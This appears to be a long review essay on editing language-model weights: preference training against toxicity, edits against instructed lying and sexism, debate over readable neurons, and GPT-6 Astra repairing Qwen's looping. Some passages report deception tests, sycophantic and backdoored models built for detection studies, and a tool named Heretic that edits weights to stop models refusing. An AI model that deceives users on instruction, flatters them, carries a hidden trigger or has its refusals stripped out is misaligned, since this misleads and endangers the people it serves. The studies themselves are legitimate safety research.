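This shift came from the sum of many tiny changes in earlier layers. In GPT-2, the many neurons that are inactive on a given token have a small negative activation instead of exactly zero. Let d be the direction that leads away from the toxic region. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1, and training changes its column by −0.01d. The neuron's contribution then changes by −0.1 × −0.01d = 0.001d. A thousand such neurons together move the stream by d, although each column has barely changed.

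Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They confirmed that the ability was still present by showing that the model could write toxic text again without retraining.

Later work disputes how much the toxic neurons contribute to DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in the original model to their average activations after DPO, and left the other neurons unchanged. If DPO works mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should reproduce most of its effect. It reproduced 23.9% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

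The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. Among those that moved it away, neurons whose columns point towards toxicity became less active, and neurons whose columns point away from it became more active. When the researchers gave only these helpful neurons their activations from the DPO-trained model, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 0.139, below the 0.210 that DPO achieved in the same test. In Llama it reached 0.278, close to DPO's 0.241. These results are partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons for moving the output away from toxicity.

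In a more convincing test, which didn't use the trained model, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to a probe. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, although the text overlapped somewhat less with the real Wikipedia continuations. If each neuron's factor is the same for every input, one could store this edit in the weights by multiplying each neuron's column by 0.99 or 1.01.

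These results show that a model can become much less toxic with little contribution from the toxic neurons, so an editor who cuts only the neurons with recognisably toxic columns may be ignoring most of the ways to fix the problem. The results don't rule out that zeroing those neurons would help, because the test only reduced their activations to the level that DPO leaves. Both studies also found that the toxic columns survive training, so DPO shares the weakness of edits that merely suppress a behaviour.

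### Obeying orders to lie or to be sexist

The models in these studies mostly continue text. A model trained to follow instructions may also behave badly because someone tells it to. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues edited five small instruction-following models to make them disobey instructions to give false or sexist answers.

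For falsehood, the researchers took 25 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and asked for a false answer in one set of prompts and a true answer in the other. They then recorded how strongly each input channel j of each weight matrix was active in the two sets. The score of a weight is

s = |Wᵢⱼ| (0.27 F − 0.73 T)

where F and T are the channel's average activity when the prompt asks for falsehood and for truth. The score is positive only if F is more than 2.7 times T. With T = 1, for example, F = 3 gives a bracket of 0.08 and F = 2 gives −0.19. The edit takes the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and deletes them, or reverses their sign. Most of that 4% turned out to be padding. Changing only the weights with positive scores, which make up less than 1% of the model, worked just as well.

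A reply counted as honest if it matched the answer the unedited model gives when asked plainly. On LIARS' BENCH, a test in which the system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user, the average share of honest replies rose from 63.0% to 84.9%. On the other test, AI Liar, it rose from 54.5% to 79.4%. These rates were 6.2 and 4.6 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. The lead was clear on three of the five models and within noise on the other two.

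The figures for one model, OLMo-2, are inconsistent. The individual results are for the 7-billion-parameter version and favour the edit, but the averages seem to include a 1-billion-parameter version. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a system prompt requiring honesty beats the edit by 17 points on the 7-billion version.

To reduce sexism, the researchers built a separate edit from 25 questions about gender. It cut sexist replies from 57.9% to 24.3% on average, while a system prompt asking for fairness cut them to 30.2%. Using both reduced the rate to 11.9%, partly because the two methods often fail on different questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edited model gave sexist answers to 38 of 116 test items and the prompted model to 44, but only 19 items drew sexist answers from both.

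The choice of weights seems to matter. In a test on five models, edits built from requests for falsehood lowered the rate of lying by 13.5 to 22.2 points, while deleting random weights of similar size changed it by 0.3 points on average. But edits built from two different sets of 25 prompts shared only about half of their important weights, so there is probably no unique set to find.

The largest reduction came on prompts that asked for a wrong answer as part of a fictional story, rather than on explicit orders to lie. The edit therefore seems to reduce compliance with requests for false statements, whatever their purpose. It made no difference when a test put honesty at a disadvantage without ordering a lie. It also lowered Llama's compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and counterfactuals from 97% to 68%, usually because the model corrected the false statement it was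 supposed to write.

The edit weakened other abilities too. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. The edited models lost 6.2 points on a test of precise formatting instructions, more than with any of the alternatives. The edit was also unreliable when the model had given a false answer earlier in the conversation. In a separate study of prompt formats, honest replies in that situation rose from 21% to 90% on Llama, but fell slightly on Phi-4-mini and from 58% to 51% on Falcon3-3B. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their edit, like DPO, may bypass the behaviour without removing it.

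On larger models, a prompt sometimes works better than an edit. OLMo-2 32B replied honestly to 82.8% of the LIARS' BENCH items with an honesty prompt and 69.8% with the edit, although on AI Liar the edit scored 52.7% and the prompt 28.6%. The edit also stays in the weights whatever the user writes, while a prompt helps only as long as the developer controls it. The researchers did not compare the edit with fine-tuning on honest answers, which might have worked as well.

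## Can individual neurons be read?

In the edits against toxicity and lying, researchers used a score to choose neurons or weights and didn't need to know what each one normally did. An editor who could read individual neurons, as a programmer reads lines of code, would have a better idea of what a cut might break. For years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were too tangled to read this way and studied other units instead. In autumn 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire and at Anthropic argued that neurons are far more readable than the field had assumed.

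### The neuron for cats and cars

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Zeroing the neuron to change how the network classifies cats would probably change how it classifies cars too.

Neurons in language models looked no easier to read. The announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls that the paper's rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14 and gave the median neuron 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

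### Superposition in three neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". As lists of activations, these are

cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1), bread = (0, 1, 1)

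If each concept activates a pair of neurons, three neurons can represent only three concepts, but 100 neurons can represent 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. However, the concepts can interfere with each other. Suppose bread activates neurons 2 and 3, while cat and chair each activate neuron 1 and a different one of those two. A later neuron that detects bread by adding up neurons 2 and 3 gets 2 when only bread is present and 1 when only a cat is. When a cat and a chair appear together, the activations are (2, 1, 1), so the detector gets 2 again, as if there were bread. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at the same time.

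It also makes cutting neurons a poor way to remove a concept. If an editor zeroes neuron 1 to remove "cat", half of the cat signal remains in neuron 2, and "chair" also loses half of its signal. With thousands of neurons and arbitrary combinations, nobody could guess which other concepts a cut would affect.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. For example, a network could store two concepts in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The concepts don't interfere because these directions are at right angles, but each neuron still reacts to both. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can become polysemantic in a way researchers can fully explain. This doesn't establish whether large networks become polysemantic for the same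 reason.

### Learned features instead of neurons

If concepts are combinations of neurons, one can try to learn the combinations. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

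‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises active features so that only a few are active on any input. Each column of D is a direction in the original network's activations, which researchers hope represents one concept. An early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported that such features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

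The copy loses information, though. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features also belong to the second network, so an editor has to translate them back into weights to change the original.

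### A second look at the evidence

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped convince the field that individual neurons respond to unrelated things, but he now believes that he and others misread the early examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another classic example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination.

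The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and to weak tools for studying it. In a model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against a shortage of neurons as the cause, since the smallest networks should then have been the hardest to interpret.

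However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, another old image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This may be due to AlexNet's outdated architecture, but it shows that readable neurons are not guaranteed.

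Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept during training and adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would be easier for an editor to handle than superposition, because a cut would damage related concepts, which are easier to think of and test. But cutting that neuron to change how a model handles "iy" would still affect "do it yourself", although Cammarata might count both as parts of one function.

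### What counts as one job

In many recent language models, two rows of weights, g and h, determine a neuron's activation:

a(x) = SiLU(g·x) (h·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor works as a gate, close to g·x when g·x is large and positive and close to zero when g·x is very negative. The second factor can have either sign. If g·x = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when h·x = 2 and about −5.7 when h·x = −2. If g·x = −3, both activations shrink to about 0.3 in size. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed column w to the residual stream, so the activation's sign determines whether it pushes the stream along w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

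He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Some of those would have a different job at each pole, and zeroing the neuron would remove both.

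The 90% figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, and perhaps three if weak ones do too. An audit can also overcount jobs. Cammarata's tool looked only at the text before a word, so it listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron in places where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. When he examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

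The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many small MLPs called experts replace each large one and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the selected experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

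The test picks a new set of neurons for every token, and a neuron that is off for one token may be among the strongest for the next, so the result doesn't show that the other 92% can be removed. Removing neurons permanently does much more damage, as Koltcov and colleagues found when they zeroed a random 5% of the neurons in the small Qwen mathematics model. A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds. If the loss were 2.0, perplexity would go up by about 6%, and as Bushnaq argued about sparse autoencoders, a small change in loss can correspond to a large amount of training.

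Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This definition of a job is broader than one based on the text alone, since two passages that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network processes them in a similar way.

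AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used a description to predict whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is probably an easy comparison.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
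- Agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result would be hard to explain if the descriptions were only vague labels. All of this works best for strong activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues also found most of a neuron's influence there. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

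*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

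Shone and Dunlap read such outputs with the J-lens (Jacobian lens), a tool that researchers fit separately to each model, as Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* explains. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This test wouldn't count a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, because a neuron can't fire with both signs on the same token. The 1% also isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of poles rather than cases.

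### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. A group that publishes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for ordinary models, without experts:

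| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still grew about twentyfold.

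The group also found that Goodfire's 8% leaves out the shared expert, a part of the model that is active on every token and that Goodfire's test did not prune. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the 2.9% limit.

The group also checked the router's effect in two other mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in those models seemed to respond to only a few kinds of token, but this was largely because the router sent each expert a narrow selection of tokens. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire used. They point out that its router depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

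None of this refutes the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. A larger model holds more knowledge and may use more single-purpose neurons at a time, and inneratom-ai plan a separate study to test the 90% directly. They also credit Transluce's November 2025 work with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. For someone editing by hand, the number of neurons matters more than the share with one main job, because nobody can check 286,000 neurons for every token, however readable each one is. AI agents might be able to check a good part of them.

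### Doubts about the larger claim

Other researchers thought people were reading too much into the essay, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) described as splitting the field. *Media Monitor* reports the criticisms that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay gives the public too optimistic a view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote one of the studies of self-repair, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

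Potts has a point about the essay, which Cammarata presents as an informal working hypothesis. But Potts made the remark before the November measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

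Some leading researchers have also stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help safety within 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Another objection concerns the text researchers use when they read neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text proves little. The author calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Shone and Dunlap list this old worry among the reasons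 researchers gave up on neurons, since explanations of a neuron had changed with the dataset.

Judging a neuron from a small sample of text seems especially risky for editing. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. In a small sample, it might look like a neuron for Colorado alone, and an editor would have no reason to check whether removing it changes how the model handles tornadoes. Unwanted behaviour also tends to appear on unusual prompts, which are rare in ordinary text.

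### Many readable neurons for one fact

Even if individual neurons can be read, an edit may have to change many of them. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. They usually had to switch off many, because the model recalls a fact through several paths. This fits the research on self-repair, in which other components partly made up for one that had been switched off. The neurons involved in recalling a fact generally stood for related concepts, so a person could read what each one contributed.

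Suppose a model's recall of one fact depends on 50 neurons, and each of these also helps it recall 20 other facts. Switching off all 50 could then weaken its recall of up to 1,000 other facts. Such side effects can occur even when a neuron is readable. An editor who cut the neuron for "John" to make a model forget who wrote the fourth Gospel would also weaken its recall of the password cracker John the Ripper. The label "John" helps the editor predict this side effect but doesn't prevent it.

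The neurons that are easiest to recognise may not matter most. Preference training against toxic language worked mainly through tiny changes to other neurons.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This may help explain why editing a fact can work in so many places. If a vector means much the same thing in most layers, an editor can write it into any of them, but other layers can also supply the old answer after the editor removes it from one.

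Being able to read individual neurons doesn't mean an editor can read the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect set of features, some connections will be irrelevant or harmful, because all the features share a residual stream with limited room. The same could happen with neurons. If one neuron writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.6, 0.8), their weights give a connection strength of 0.6, even if the two never fire on the same text. An editor who traces a behaviour through the weights alone may therefore follow connections that the model doesn't use.

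Pushing a single neuron hard enough can still have a large effect. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron from layer 7 pushed up, for example, it replied, "I am a smallpox virus."

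In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that pushing on neurons selected by reading them could steer a model about as well as trained methods. But steering a model towards a behaviour is a different task from removing one. The pushes in the persona experiment added a vector between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector, so they show what a neuron's column can do when added at great strength. They don't show that the model's persona normally depends on that neuron, or that removing the neuron would change the model's answers.

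## A language model repaired by another language model

In November 2026, one language model removed an unwanted behaviour from another by editing its weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics without gradient descent. In its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the length limit. Astra found this fault and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model, to correct it. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

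Takehi and colleagues at MIT coined the term weight-space programming for this kind of work and predicted that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. They also released the complete logs. Other researchers have since rebuilt and simplified the edit, and several dispute how well Astra understood what it was doing.

### Finding and reversing the looping direction

Astra worked in a Python session with the weights loaded. It could run Qwen 50 times, each time on a whole batch of practice problems or texts. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not explain how to fix it, as ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, points out. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the main steps from the logs:

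1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles.
2. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream's vector for every token at one layer.
3. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts, did the same for the productive ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction u along which the stream moves when Qwen loops.
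4. It subtracted a multiple of u from columns of the MLP matrices in layers 15 and 19.

For a column w, the last step is

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

Setting α = 1 removes the direction u from a column, and a larger α reverses it. If a column adds 0.2 along u when its neuron fires, then with α = 6 it adds 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0, so the neuron pushes Qwen away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. Astra tried several values of α, each on a fresh batch of practice problems.

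| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Going beyond α = 1 probably helped because other layers also write along u, and the two edited layers could then offset that contribution. Astra limited the final edit to the 64 columns in each of these two layers that wrote the most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

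The random direction did very little, so the choice of u mattered. Koltcov and colleagues write that the experiment contains no comparison with random edits of the same size. Barry found this random-direction comparison in the logs, but it was part of the search, so we can't infer from it how a random version of the final edit would score on MATH-500.

### What the edit fixed

The repair carried over to tests other than the one Astra was working towards, including GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

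| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Barry measured 50.9% on MATH-500 with the same edit, close to the 52.1% that *A Bias in Disguise* reports. But a third of the answers still reached the limit, so the edit reduced the looping but did not eliminate it.

The edit also didn't teach Qwen any mathematics. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Takehi and colleagues accept this interpretation, and say that the edit removed an obstacle to using an ability Qwen already had.

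Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that in an independent re-run, the unedited Qwen scored 44–52% at the same length limit with thinking mode off, which is Qwen's default. A user who only wanted better answers could therefore have left thinking mode off instead of editing the model. The edit did repair a fault in thinking mode, so it has some value as an experiment, but "six times better at mathematics" is a misleading description of it.

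Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model samples its next word. Qwen's documentation warns that the sampling settings used in the experiment can cause loops, and the gain from the edit is reportedly much smaller under other settings.

Maier also points out that Astra did the task only once for each budget of forward passes, with uneven results. With 25 passes, it scored just 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, where it had scored 49.0% with 10 passes. With only one run per budget, it is unclear whether the jump to 48.1% on MATH-500 with 50 passes came from the larger budget or from luck.

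### Would a human have done the same?

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. To fix a looping model, Goedecke would write some texts that loop and some that don't, find the difference in the residual stream, see which weights contribute most to it, and trim them. A tool called Heretic already does much the same to stop models from refusing requests.

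This seems right about the method. All the pieces of Astra's edit existed before, and the Qwen repair doesn't fit the original post's claim that the results go well beyond what one would expect from humans. But an agent that can do ten hours of ordinary interpretability research by itself could be very useful to someone with many faults to fix. Goedecke is impressed too, and mainly doubts that editing weights directly will replace training.

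ZhiW describes Astra's edit as a form of activation steering, in which researchers push a model's activations along a fixed direction while it runs. Within each layer, Astra made a rank-one edit that adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, where h is the list of neuron activations, v sets how much each column of the weight matrix changes, and u is the direction of the push. The strength of the push, v·h, depends on the input, and the push is built into the weights.

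Seen this way, the job splits into finding u and choosing v. Astra found u in about 15 minutes and spent about 8 hours on v, mostly by trial and error. Barry noticed that one can write down what v has to do:

- On tokens where Qwen is looping, v·h should be at most −δ, so that the edit pushes away from u.
- On tokens where Qwen is still reasoning productively, v·h should lie between −ε and ε, so that the edit does almost nothing.
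- The sum of the absolute values of v's entries should be as small as possible, which tends to make most of them exactly zero.

Here δ and ε are small positive numbers that the researcher chooses. All the conditions are linear in v, so this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. No v satisfies every condition, so Barry's program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. It needs a couple of runs of about a minute each, and edits 8 columns per layer, compared with Astra's 64.

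| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

(Barry's count for Astra's edit is slightly below 131,072, presumably because rounding left some weights at their old values.)

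The method in the last row finds u without a language model. A simple repetition detector labelled the tokens in Qwen's answers, and Barry took the difference between the two averages. But both programs used the layers Astra had picked, so they replace only part of its search.

Writing the eight texts may have been Astra's most useful idea. ZhiW found that a direction from short invented texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real output. Barry's results show a smaller gap, about 4 points on each of the two mathematics tests and none on IFEval. The direction from real output still worked quite well.

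### The missing comparison with training

Gradient descent can fix the same fault with a similarly small edit. *A Bias in Disguise* describes training only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on Qwen's own correct answers to practice problems. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised accuracy to only 16.3%.

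These trained edits concentrate on one position of the residual stream in each of the first three layers, where the value hardly varies from token to token. Changing the weights that multiply this value is therefore almost the same as adding a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those positions. This fix therefore affects all tokens in the same way, while the effect of Astra's fix depends on how strongly the chosen neurons fire.

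Whether Astra's edit or the trained edits work better depends on how long the model may write. Under Takehi and colleagues' settings, the trained edits do better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, with 39.5% against 6.7% at about 4,000. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit does better, with 52.1% against about 45.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength trained one gave 62.2% and needed half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. The looping direction therefore can't be the whole fault, because a second edit would then have had much less left to fix.

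### Reading weights without running the network

In the Qwen repair, Astra could run code and watch the model's behaviour. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the original post makes this easy to miss because it presents the repair next to experiments in which Astra saw only a printed list of numbers. Understanding a network from its weights alone would be a much stronger ability than running tests and adjusting the weights, because an editor with that ability could find faults that no test triggers.

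The results without tools are mixed. Astra correctly named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play, and the shape that each of three others had learned to draw. It also repaired a network that had to back up a toy car before jumping a ramp. The network failed in all 256 attempts before the edit, and succeeded in all 1,024 after Astra changed 3.5% of its weights in a single reply. The repair result rests on one network and one edit.

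Astra did worse with language models. It was given pairs of nearly identical models, one of which Takehi and colleagues had made sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user). From the weights alone, it failed to identify the sycophantic model in each of four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right about all three pairs it was given, a result random guessing would produce one time in eight.

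Reading the game networks was also easier than it sounds, because their inputs are the cells of a small grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". The size of the weights leaving each input shows which cells matter, and Goedecke used three lines of code to turn these sizes into a recognisable map of each game. In Breakout, for example, the weights for the "agent" inputs form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves.

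In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three other games to test whether Astra reads more than this map. They first confirmed the original result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each right in 12 of 12 attempts, and both performed at chance when the weights were shuffled. In the new games, Astra reliably recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. It found all nine holes in Whac-A-Mole and named the game, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the action that whacks the mole for one the player avoids.

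Weaker models can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for three of the games from an open model on a laptop, after 46 to 65 minutes each. In Goworek and colleagues' larger sample, the same model was right 50 times out of 132, compared with 17 out of 116 when the weights were shuffled, so it was getting some information from the weights, but not reliably.

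Networks that Astra writes itself are far easier to read. Its Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and two language models independently translated those weights into ordinary Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra had apparently worked out a set of rules and encoded them. This approach works less well where nobody can state the rules. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and about 97% for training. The networks that need repair are trained ones, which use nearly all of their weights.

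Goworek and colleagues then ran a test closer to a safety check. They trained small language models with a backdoor that makes them write gibberish after a particular keyword, and asked Astra which of two models had the backdoor. Astra could read the files but not run code.

| Task | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted throughout training | 10 of 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
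| Backdoor added by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | about 1 in 6 |
| Add-on trained to lie or run a scam, next to a harmless one | 23 of 32 | about 1 in 100 |

Astra never found the keyword or described the bad behaviour. For the fine-tuned backdoor, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. An edit based on that diagnosis would have changed the wrong thing, even in the runs where Astra picked the right model.

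*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its own reading test, and describes the model's approach as "local arithmetic plus priors". It warns that if a model can't reliably tell what a network does from its weights, an edit that improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding.

### Design against trial and error

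One can test that warning by changing how much search the editor may do, as Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) did in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*. Their experiment was part of OpenWSP, a set of 152 tasks on open language models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. The agents worked in Python without gradients. To stop the agents from looking up the models, the researchers shuffled the order of the neurons and attention heads, which leaves the models' behaviour unchanged.

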